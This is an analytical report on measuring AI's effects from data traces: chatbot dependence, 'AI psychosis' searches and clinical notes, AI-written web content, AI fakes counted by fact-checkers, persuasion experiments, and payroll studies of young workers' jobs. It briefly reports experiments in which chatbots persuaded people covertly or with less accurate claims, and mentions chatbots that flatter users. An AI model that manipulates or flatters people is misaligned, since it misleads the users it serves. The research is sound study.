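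The experiment also provides some evidence about dependence, which it wasn't designed to measure. If most regular users were dependent, two weeks without AI should have made them miserable, and on average it didn't. But only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which probably excluded many of the most dependent. Of the 263 people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 49 had used AI when they weren't supposed to, even though they risked losing an $80 bonus. Some of them may have been unable to stop, while others may just have needed AI for work.

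People who reported using AI for longer each day didn't benefit more from stopping. This could be another sign that time is a poor proxy for dependence, but errors in the self-reported times could also be hiding a real difference. People with older accounts did benefit more.

### Could population data show an effect this small?

Suppose that three adults in ten use chatbots as these participants did, and that this makes each of them 0.10 standard deviations lonelier. Average loneliness in the whole population would rise by 0.03 standard deviations. If 20% of people had counted as lonely before, about 20.8% would now.

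To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two surveys, at the usual 5% significance level, each survey needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2$$

people. For a difference of 0.03, that is about 17,400 people in each. Two surveys the size of AISI's, with about 2,000 people each, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.09 or more. Even the larger surveys would show only that loneliness had risen, and many other things could have caused that.

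Researchers have little chance of detecting such a change in traces. If the number of posts about loneliness were exactly proportional to the number of lonely people, it would rise by 4%. A new recommendation algorithm or a few weeks of news coverage could easily change it by more than that.

But the average effect can be small even when a minority is severely harmed. If one user in 20 became lonelier by two standard deviations and nobody else was affected, the average effect would also be 0.10 standard deviations. Doctors and families might notice those people long before a national survey did.

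### Searches for "AI psychosis"

People who notice a case of "AI psychosis" may look up the term. According to Fractl, a marketing agency, Google users searched for it about 150,000 times in one month of 2025, after a rise of 2,285% (about 24-fold) in a quarter. Mental illness almost certainly didn't increase that much in three months.

Most of the growth probably came from the spread of the phrase. The series had to start near zero, however many people were ill, because nobody could search for the term before it existed. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) attributes much of the public concern to a few prominent cases and to lawsuits against Character.AI in 2024 and 2025. It also criticises the term for grouping conditions that psychiatrists usually keep separate, and for sometimes making fairly ordinary beliefs sound like an illness.

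Someone with a delusion usually doesn't recognise it as one, so a search for "AI psychosis" is more likely to come from a worried relative, a student or a journalist than from the person affected. Searches for "AI addiction" should come from the people affected more of the time, since people often know that they can't stop.

To find out what drives these searches, an analyst could plot them week by week against the number of news articles and mark the dates of relevant events. Nobody seems to have published such a plot for either term. The most useful events would be those that made news but took nothing away from users:

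| Date | Event | Did users lose something? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Replika removes erotic role-play | Yes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 | Yes |
| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania | No |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o for good | Yes |
| February 2026 | News sites report a Danish study of psychiatric patients | No |

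Searches for "AI addiction" are probably following the news if they jump as much after OpenAI's estimates as after the loss of GPT-4o. Searches driven by new cases should start to rise before the coverage and stay high after it fades. Monthly data couldn't separate the two events of February 2026 because they are too close together.

Some researchers treat searches as a measure of attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that uses Google Trends to distinguish a real increase in risk from a burst of reports caused by publicity. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, a guide to such methods, also treats search data as a record of public interest, not of how common a disease is.

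News coverage is also a poor guide to the number of cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Stuff, 2026) analyses 71 articles from a Google News search for stories published since November 2022. The articles covered only 36 cases. They concentrated on suicide and hospitalisation, and often blamed the chatbot on limited evidence.

### What psychiatric records add

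*The Parallel Consultation* explains that AI psychosis is not an established diagnosis, so health records have no standard category to count as a reference measure. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark instead searched the clinical notes of psychiatric patients in one region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, according to the university's *New research*. The most common problems involved delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

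*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (NR Times, 2026) reports that the search covered nearly 54,000 patients, so the 38 were about 0.07% of the total. OpenAI estimates that the same share of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, but the match is a coincidence, because the Danish figure is a share of people already in psychiatric care and depends on what their doctors wrote down.

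Doctors in these hospitals didn't routinely ask about chatbots. PsyPost reports that the search found 181 notes mentioning them, about 126 patients. The researchers judged that chatbots had harmed 38 of these patients, or 30%. The share among all patients who use chatbots is probably much lower, because doctors have little reason to record harmless uses, such as planning a holiday with ChatGPT. But 38 is probably an undercount, since many patients won't have mentioned a harmful conversation, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls these cases the tip of the iceberg.

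Aarhus University reports that the number of clinical notes describing potentially harmful use rose over time. Østergaard thinks greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise. The news stories that lead people to search for "AI psychosis" also reach psychiatrists, who may then start asking about chatbots. If searches and clinical notes rise together, news coverage may be causing both increases.

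A clinician's note is much better evidence about an individual patient than a forum post, because the clinician has examined the person and may know what they were like before they used a chatbot. It is also better than a voluntary report. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) describes 185 voluntary reports, including 126 that involved ChatGPT and 15 that involved Character.AI. ChatGPT has far more users, so these numbers don't show which chatbot is more dangerous.

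Clinics could make their records more useful by asking every new patient whether they use a chatbot, whether they have tried to stop, and what happened when they did. If a third of the Danish patients used chatbots and doctors heard about one harmful case in ten, the true number would be 380 cases among 18,000 users, or about 2%. Both assumptions are guesses, but a question on the admission form would measure how many patients use chatbots.

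## Can traces show whether AI spreads false beliefs?

A clinic can ask patients whether they have tried to stop using a chatbot, but there is no point in asking people which of their beliefs are false. Analysts therefore tend to measure something easier, such as how much text or video AI produces, and treat it as a sign of what people believe. Four different quantities are involved:

| Quantity | Traces that measure it | Main sources of error |
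|---|---|---|
| AI-made content | Web archives and collections of documents, checked with detection software | Human writing that resembles AI's, and AI writing that doesn't |
| False AI-made content | Fact-checks and posts that users flag | Falsehoods nobody checks, and AI text nobody recognises |
| People's exposure to it | Browsing records and view counts | Phone apps, private chats and repeat views |
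| Changed beliefs | None directly; comments and shares give hints | People who comment may not think like those who only look |

The amount of false content AI produces, the number of people who see it and the number who believe it can change independently. AI could write a million false articles that nobody reads, or one fake image could reach millions of people who all recognise it as a joke.

### How much of the web AI writes

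The broadest recent estimate of AI-made text comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the open web, and used software to classify the text as human or AI. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

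The raw share of flagged pages would be a poor estimate because detectors make many mistakes. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on pages archived before 2022, so nearly every flag on them had to be wrong. They had set their main detector to flag 1% of the human texts in a test set, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. To check that these were false alarms, they ran a commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged.

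When tested on texts known to come from AI, the detector caught about 72% of the English ones. The correction works much like the Rogan–Gladen formula for chat logs. If the detector flagged 30% of English pages, the corrected share would be (0.30 − 0.045) ÷ (0.72 − 0.045), or 38%. The full model also uses a second detector for English and separate error rates for different kinds of page.

The 17% estimate for pages with no English is less certain. The detector caught only 36% of the AI text in other languages, which was written by models from around 2023. If the detector catches 50% of what current models write, the true share is closer to 12%.

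These figures count AI text whether or not it is false. A page counts if a roofing contractor asked a chatbot to tidy up a list of services. The figures also don't measure what people read, because AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Visokay and colleagues measured connectedness with PageRank, which estimates how much time someone following links at random would spend on each site. By a rough calculation from their figures, such a person would find AI text on 16% to 21% of pages, instead of 24%.

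AI's share of new pages can also level off while its share of all pages keeps rising, because the new pages are added to older ones that people wrote. Visokay and colleagues cite analyses by the firm Graphite in which AI's share of new English articles stayed roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026.

### Counting telltale words

Researchers can also estimate how much of a collection of texts is AI-generated without classifying individual documents. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a method that starts with known human-written and AI-generated texts, then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the collection.

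A simpler method counts words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal". The estimated share of AI-assisted documents is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{m - 1}{e - 1}$$

where $m$ is how many times more common the words are than they would have been without AI, and $e$ is how many times more often they appear in AI-assisted writing than in other writing.

The analyst can't observe either number directly. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found 55.4 marker words per 10,000 in 2025, compared with 27.0 expected from the pre-2023 trend, so $m$ is about 2.05. To estimate $e$, the analyst needs documents known to be AI-assisted. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) found 392 astronomy papers whose authors disclosed using a language model. These papers used marker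 words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the normal rate. If the same range applied to engineering, the AI-assisted share could be anywhere from 18% to 66%.

Saad and Ting estimate that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 had AI assistance, though only 0.81% disclosed it. The statistical margin is eight points either way. They also tried three assumptions about how common the words would have become without AI, and the choice of assumption could add another 26 points. Almost all the authors who disclosed AI use said it was for grammar, clarity or editing, so a high share doesn't show that the papers are wrong.

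Word counts become a less reliable sign of AI writing once people know which words to look for. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. By 2024, 11 of 17 marker words had more than doubled from their level in 2021–22, but by 2026 only six were still that common. Writers had learned to avoid the well-known marker words, and newer models used them less.

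This can make growing AI use look like a decline. Suppose that 40% of papers are AI-assisted and use marker words 3.5 times as often as the rest. The words are then twice as common as they would be without AI, and the formula correctly gives 40%. Two years later, 60% of papers are AI-assisted, but they use the words only 1.5 times as often as the rest, so the words are only 1.3 times as common. An analyst who still assumes 3.5 will conclude that AI use has fallen to 12%.

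Saad and Ting avoid this by measuring the marker words again every quarter in papers that disclose AI use. They found that the excess more than halved between 2023 and 2026. Their correction assumes that authors who disclose AI use write much like those who don't, although the model allows for some difference. The method would be hard to apply to false news stories, whose authors rarely disclose a chatbot's help.

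### Which falsehoods get counted

Researchers who count false AI-made content mostly rely on other people to find it. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) used Community Notes, where users of X write corrections to misleading posts. Between January 2023 and January 2025, 82,076 posts received a note that users with differing views rated as helpful. The researchers used a language model to identify 6,024 of these posts (7.3%) whose notes referred to AI-generated content.

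A fake therefore counts only if someone writes a note about it, enough people rate the note as helpful, and the note mentions AI. The last condition probably excludes most AI-written text, because a reader can show that a claim is false without knowing whether AI wrote it. The AI share was about 9% among posts with images or video and 3% among the rest. If AI had really written a fifth of the posts without media, the true overall share would have been about 12%.

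Drolsbach and colleagues also found that AI-made posts were more likely to go viral than other misleading posts. But people have more reason to correct a post that is spreading, so the comparison leaves out fakes that nobody noticed.

Professional fact-checkers report higher shares. The European Digital Media Observatory, EDMO (2025), counted 205 articles about AI-generated content among 1,486 fact-checks in November 2025, or 14%. For December, EDMO (2026) counted 252 of 1,605, or 16%, and called it a new record. For February, EDMO (2026) counted 211 of 1,253, or 17%. The number of articles about AI-generated content fell by 16% between December and February, and their share rose only because the number of other fact-checks fell by a larger percentage.

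These figures come from a monthly questionnaire to the network's 55 member organisations, according to an interview published by the EESC, an EU advisory body. The monthly total can therefore depend on which members reply and how many staff they have, as well as on how much false content is circulating.

Some counts have no useful denominator. Agência Brasil (2026) reports on a survey of 1,294 fact-checks by the Brazilian outlet Lupa. Of the cases involving AI, 81.2% dated from January 2024 or later. More AI fakes were probably circulating by then, but fact-checkers were also looking harder for them.

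*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cases made up 24% of all fact-checks at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. The 24% includes cases in which fact-checkers only suspected AI. Of the 112 cases in the study, Full Fact was certain about 33 and almost certain about another 13. Counting only those 46 would lower the share to about 10%, a drop almost as large as the reported rise.

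### What people come across

Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* comes closer to measuring exposure. Pew bought records of about 2.5 million page visits by 900 American adults in March 2025. In that month, 58% made at least one Google search that produced an AI-written summary, while 13% visited the website of a chatbot or other AI tool. In web browsers, at least, far more people came across AI text while searching for something else than sought out an AI tool.

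The 58% figure counts someone who saw one summary in a month the same as someone who saw 300. Pew also received only the addresses of the pages people visited, and used a script to fetch the text that a visitor might see. If Google added a summary between the visit and the fetch, Pew would have counted one that the person didn't see. Aral and colleagues repeated the same searches and found that Google was rapidly expanding its AI answers around then, so any delay would tend to make the figure too high.

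Visits to pages that mention AI are an even weaker measure. Three-quarters of the panel visited a social media page that mentioned AI, but in many cases the mention was only a link to Meta's AI tool in Facebook's sidebar.

The panel data leave out phone apps, personalised feeds, pages that require a login, and devices that people didn't register, such as work computers. Someone who used the ChatGPT app for an hour a day and watched fake videos on TikTok could appear to have had no contact with AI. Even when people used a chatbot in a browser, Pew could see the visit but not the conversation.

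Better records of exposure would still not show which AI text was false. A researcher could match the pages people visited against published fact-checks, but fact-checkers examine only a tiny part of what people read. Running a detector on every page would find AI text, but most of it is harmless.

### Chatbots against search engines

The best evidence about beliefs comes from experiments. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the trials behind AISI's finding that chatbots inform people about as well as search engines. In the main trial, 1,147 people in the UK rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four topics with a randomly assigned tool, either a chatbot or an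 ordinary search engine, and rated the statements again.

In the statistical model, doing research widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones by 0.26 points. Chatbots widened it by only 0.02 points more than search did, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been worse than search by about a third of the benefit of doing research, or better by about half of it.

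Luettgau and colleagues argue that the difference is negligible, partly because this interval contains the whole range of differences they had decided in advance to treat as practically zero. The usual equivalence test instead requires the interval to fit inside that range. A comparison of statistical models did favour the one with no difference. The trial suggests that a large disadvantage for chatbots is unlikely, but it does not rule out a modest one.

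In a separate trial with 1,711 people, researchers instructed GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction left people noticeably worse informed than using ordinary GPT-4o did. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* describes similar experiments in the United States on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and on most measures did about as well as people who used Google.

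These results are reassuring about people who use a chatbot to look something up. They apply less well to someone who comes across a fake video or talks for months to a chatbot that flatters them. Luettgau and colleagues point out that they tested few models, in short sessions. They also note that search engines now include AI summaries, so search has become more like the chatbots they compared it with.

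The strongest evidence for concern comes from chatbots instructed to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), chatbots talked with UK adults, typically for about nine minutes, and argued for an assigned position on a political issue. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) more than a written message from the same model, which implies a shift of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. With GPT-4.5, conversation was 52% more persuasive. The techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

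Experiments before real elections also found large effects. *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*, from heise online, reports on studies in the United States, Britain and Poland that sometimes shifted preferences by about 10 percentage points.

One likely reason persuasive instructions mattered in these experiments but not in AISI's trial is that the tasks differed. People in AISI's trial researched facts, could steer the conversation, and then took a test on a range of true and false statements. In the persuasion experiments, the chatbot argued for one position and the researchers measured agreement with it. People can also change their minds because of something true, so a change of opinion doesn't show that they formed a false belief.

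Persuasion can leave a trace when it leads people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots tried to get people to sign real UK petitions without revealing their intent to persuade. In principle, a sudden rise in signatures could help reveal a campaign that used chatbots this way. But signatures also surge after news stories and celebrity endorsements, so a rise alone would not show that AI was responsible.

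Chat logs can't easily show which part of a conversation changed someone's mind, even in an experiment. As *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains, random assignment shows the effect of being given a certain kind of chatbot, but each person then shapes what the chatbot writes. In its example, a therapist and an internet troll who are both given a rude chatbot might have quite different conversations with it. Similarly, people whose chats contain many false claims may hold more false beliefs afterward because they already held them and asked questions that invited agreement.

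### 112 British fakes

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues tried to judge which AI fakes could do real damage. Their study, which AISI funded and the researchers published in October 2026, covers the 112 Full Fact cases. For each one, they asked whether it gave people a substantially false idea, whether acting on that idea would matter, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people had the means and the motive to act. They stopped at the first "no":

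| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 17 |
| Acting on it would not matter | 19 |
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| Believers lacked the means or motive to act | 6 |
| "Substantive potential" for harm | 46 |

The narrowly inaccurate cases include a fake picture of Nicolás Maduro in American custody, though he really was in custody. The 46 cases with potential for harm include an image shared by Elon Musk of a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital, and a video in which a fake public health expert promoted menopause supplements.

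The study's standard for proven harm is much higher. To conclude that a fake caused harm "beyond reasonable doubt", researchers must investigate and find no other reasonable explanation. The study does not claim that any of the 46 cases meets this standard. One fake image showed a man injured in the Bondi Beach shooting having fake blood applied to his face. People responded with antisemitic abuse and threats. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that this could have damaged the man's health, but found no evidence that it had.

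It would therefore be wrong to report that 41% of AI fakes are harmful. Full Fact chooses claims partly because they might hurt people, so the share with potential for harm is probably lower among fakes in general. All 112 cases involve known or suspected AI, so there is no comparison group of ordinary falsehoods. Human impersonators may have made some of the fake recordings of politicians.

The judgments about belief rely on another weak trace, the comments and other responses people left. A fake video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had more than 1.8 million views, and the responses were overwhelmingly sceptical, which is some evidence that few people believed it. But viewers who spot a fake may be more likely to comment than those who are taken in, and a thousand comments would be only about one for every 1,800 views.

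View counts were a poor guide to potential harm. Of the 22 fakes with at least a million views, more than half had little or no potential to cause harm. A fake video of a Conservative MP defecting to Reform UK came up at Prime Minister's Questions, even though it got only about 2,000 views, which would have put it near the bottom of a ranking by views.

The study also shows how the count of AI fakes could change with the means of detecting them. Visual or audio glitches helped to identify 68 of the fakes, but models are producing fewer glitches. Watermarks were present in 36, 13 of them invisible and detectable only with Google's SynthID system. In May 2026 Google announced that OpenAI and Nvidia would also adopt its watermark. Fact-checkers will then be able to confirm AI's role in more cases, so the number of confirmed AI fakes could rise even if the total number of fakes doesn't.

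Only two of the 112 cases were text from a chatbot. Fact-checkers mostly see what people post in public, so this count doesn't show that chatbots rarely give false answers. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues suggest further research on chatbot text.

On monitoring, they mainly advise the government to guarantee independent researchers, including accredited fact-checkers, secure access to data from platforms, search engines and AI systems, with faster access during elections. They also want platforms to publish how accurate their detection tools are and to work together on spotting copycat content. Data access would help most with measuring exposure, because platforms shared so little audience data that the researchers consider their own view counts almost certainly too low.

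### Who can still study the platforms

Outsiders used to have better access to platform data. CrowdTangle, a free tool owned by Meta, let researchers and journalists see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it in August 2024. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers, and most news organisations aren't eligible. Twitter, whose open data had attracted flu researchers, ended free access in 2023, shortly before it became X. Its largest data packages have cost tens of thousands of dollars a month.

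X still lets anyone download Community Notes data, which helps explain why researchers use it. But X restricts other data, so Drolsbach and colleagues could estimate the poster's political leaning for only 27,985 of the 82,076 posts they studied, about a third.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a company directly for public data. For private data, such as how many people a recommendation system showed a post to, they must apply through a national regulator, which checks the project and the applicants. The research has to concern serious risks to society within the EU, so a study of British or American voters alone would not qualify.

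Researchers have been able to apply for companies' private data only since 29 October 2025, so even the first applicants have had little more than a year to win approval, obtain the data and analyse them. Researchers have had a right to public data for longer, but companies have resisted providing it. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. A legal right to data is most useful for slow research. If an election is two weeks away, a fact-checker who needs to know how far a fake has spread can't wait for a court or a regulator to act.

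Researchers can also get data directly from users instead of from the companies. The National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University in Boston recruits volunteers who install software that records much of what they see online. David Lazer, who identified the problems with Google Flu Trends, helps to lead it. Because the data come from people's own devices, they can include personalised feeds that Pew's script could not reach. The observatory can also survey the same people about their beliefs.

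That lets researchers connect exposure with belief, but only for content that many people see. Suppose a fake reaches 1% of a panel and shifts the beliefs of those who see it by 0.1 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, researchers would need about 800 people who saw the fake, and therefore a panel of about 80,000. People who see a fake about migrants may also follow accounts that post about migrants every day, and researchers would have to allow for that.

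## Can job and payroll data show what AI does to employment?

Jobs are easier to count than beliefs because payroll firms record whom an employer paid each month, and analysts can check those records against official figures. But no record shows how many people would have had jobs without AI. Economists estimate this by comparing occupations where AI could do much of the work with occupations where it could do little, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Careful researchers have used this comparison to reach opposite conclusions about AI's effect on young Americans' employment.

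### How exposure scores work

Many of these studies use an AI exposure score that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. It starts from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. In the most common version, GPT-4 gave a task 1 if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks:

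$$E_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} e_{ij}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of tasks in occupation $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the score of task $i$. If an occupation has 20 tasks, of which eight score 1 and four score 0.5, its exposure is 0.5. Every task counts equally, however much time it takes. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for 923 occupations, from 0 for dishwashers to 1 for mathematicians.

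Other scores are based on what people use AI for. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, uses a score from Anthropic that gives more weight to tasks people hand over to AI completely. By that measure, 40% of American workers are in jobs with no exposure to AI.

A fixed score also misses changes within an occupation. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) scored 9.4 million American job adverts individually. Average exposure declined from the third quarter of 2023. Firms advertising fewer exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for another 39%. If a firm still hires junior analysts but has changed their tasks, a study that gives analysts one fixed score would miss the change.

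Once economists have sorted the occupations, they compare how employment grew in each group:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{Y_{\text{exposed, after}} \,/\, Y_{\text{exposed, before}}}{Y_{\text{other, after}} \,/\, Y_{\text{other, before}}} - 1$$

where $Y$ is the number of people employed. The gap measures the effect of AI only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. A pre-trend, meaning a difference that was already growing before ChatGPT, is a sign that they wouldn't have.

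### A 19% gap among the youngest workers

The strongest case for an effect comes from ADP, a payroll company that covers more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, which had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19% relative to the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 − 1). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

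Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a public dashboard that the same researchers help run. The dashboard covers 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million people with a known occupation in November 2022. Since then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. At those rates, the gap between the two groups would have reached about 18% by April 2026. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

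The October update to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard gives separate figures for young women and men. Over the past year, employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 5.4% for women and 3.1% for men. In the least exposed jobs, it fell by 3.6% for women and rose by 1.1% for men. The gap between the two groups of jobs therefore grew by about 1.8 percentage points for women and 4.2 for men, compared with averages of 5.8 and 5.2 a year since 2022. The gap may be growing more slowly, but the least exposed jobs make up only 6.4% of the sample, so a single year's figures could be misleading.

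Headlines about this study exaggerate how fast the gap has grown. The first version, in August 2025, reported a gap of 13%, but that figure came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the current measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report a 13% cut in hiring at American companies that adopted AI, which seems to be the figure from the first version. If so, their description is wrong, because the study compares occupations and can't identify which firms adopted AI.

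The 19% gap measures how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell relative to less exposed jobs, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. If each group of jobs employed 1,000 young people and 100 moved from the exposed jobs to the others, the gap would be 900 ÷ 1,100 − 1, or −18%, although everyone would still have work. The formula counts each move twice, as a loss to one group and a gain to the other.

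Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks rather than to get help with them. That is probably the study's best evidence that AI contributed to the losses, since there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would affect those occupations more.

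### What the controls remove

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations. The table shows how each adjustment changes the employment gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. These estimates use firms that ADP has observed since January 2018, and the ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap, in percentage points | 95% interval |
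|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms shrinks it only slightly. This is evidence that the gap isn't entirely due to technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and then stopping.

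Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it's hard to know whether to adjust. Doing so would remove part of AI's effect if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. But if demand for graduates fell for some other reason, we would wrongly attribute that fall to AI by not adjusting. These explanations are hard to separate in the data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

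There was also a pre-trend. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the first 13 points of the fall only undid the pandemic boom, and that this reversal was complete by about November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment well below its 2018–19 level, which a return to normal wouldn't explain.

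They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The dashboard's notes say that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes.

### Unemployment claims rose before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues make the strongest case against blaming AI. They used monthly state records of people claiming unemployment benefit from January 2015 to October 2025, sorted into 22 broad groups by previous occupation. For each group, they divided the number of claimants by the number of people employed to get a rough probability of being unemployed and claiming benefit, which they call unemployment risk.

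This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed. From early 2022 that gap shrank sharply, and in some quarters between 2023 and 2025 it disappeared. In the most exposed groups, risk started to rise months before ChatGPT came out and levelled off afterwards, the reverse of what one would expect if ChatGPT had started the rise.

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. To see whether this could explain the change, Frank and colleagues ran a regression that, in simplified form, is

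$$\ln u_{jt} = a_t + b\,E_j + c\,(E_j \times r_t) + d\,(E_j \times P_t) + e_{jt}$$

Here $u_{jt}$ is the unemployment risk of occupation group $j$ in month $t$, $a_t$ is the general level of risk that month, $E_j$ is the group's AI exposure, and $r_t$ is the Federal Reserve's interest rate. $P_t$ is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, and $e_{jt}$ is the error. The coefficient $b$ measures the usual advantage of exposed occupations, $c$ measures how much that advantage changes when the interest rate rises by one point, and $d$ measures any further change after ChatGPT's release.

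Suppose a fully exposed occupation has a log risk 0.6 lower than an unexposed one when the interest rate is zero, and each percentage point on the rate reduces this advantage by 0.1. If the rate rises to 5%, the advantage shrinks to 0.1. If an analyst leaves out the interest rate term, the lost 0.5 will appear in the regression as an effect of whatever else changed between the two periods, including ChatGPT.

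Something like this happened in the real data. The ChatGPT effect is large and highly significant until the model includes the interest rate term. The ChatGPT terms are then not significant and barely improve the model's fit, adding less than 0.001 to its R².

This shows that the simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect. Interest rates were near zero until March 2022 and above 5% for much of 2023 and 2024, so high rates and ChatGPT mostly coincided. When two causes overlap this much, a regression may not be able to separate their effects, and the result can look like no effect. The interest rate term will also pick up anything else that hurt exposed occupations at the same time. Frank and colleagues mention the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology and a 2022 tax change that made American firms spread deductions for software development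 over five years. They say they can't tell which of these mattered most.

### Two ways to adjust for interest rates

Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the gap in the payroll study, but it eliminates the ChatGPT effect in the study of unemployment claims. One reason is that the two studies use very different adjustments.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a score for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Construction is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI, and occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to rates. Adjusting for rates therefore couldn't remove much of the gap. But the rate-sensitivity scores come from data before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

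Frank and colleagues use AI exposure itself as the measure of sensitivity to interest rates. This avoids relying on old estimates, but any harm that AI did while rates were high could be counted as an effect of interest rates. The payroll study may therefore adjust too little for interest rates, and the unemployment study too much.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that exposure to AI and sensitivity to interest rates are closely linked. About 38% of the most exposed workers are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% of the least exposed. But their evidence that these industries are especially sensitive to rates comes from the same earlier research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used to find a negative correlation between exposure and rate sensitivity. Iscenko and Curto Millet both work at Google, which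 has an interest in the answer, though their data raise a serious problem for Brynjolfsson and colleagues' argument.

### How a hiring freeze affects the youngest workers

Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed 238 million online job adverts and found that adverts for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell for the rest of the year. They also note that almost half of the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for companies, until that August, so it seems unlikely that so many firms had already reorganised their work around a new chatbot.

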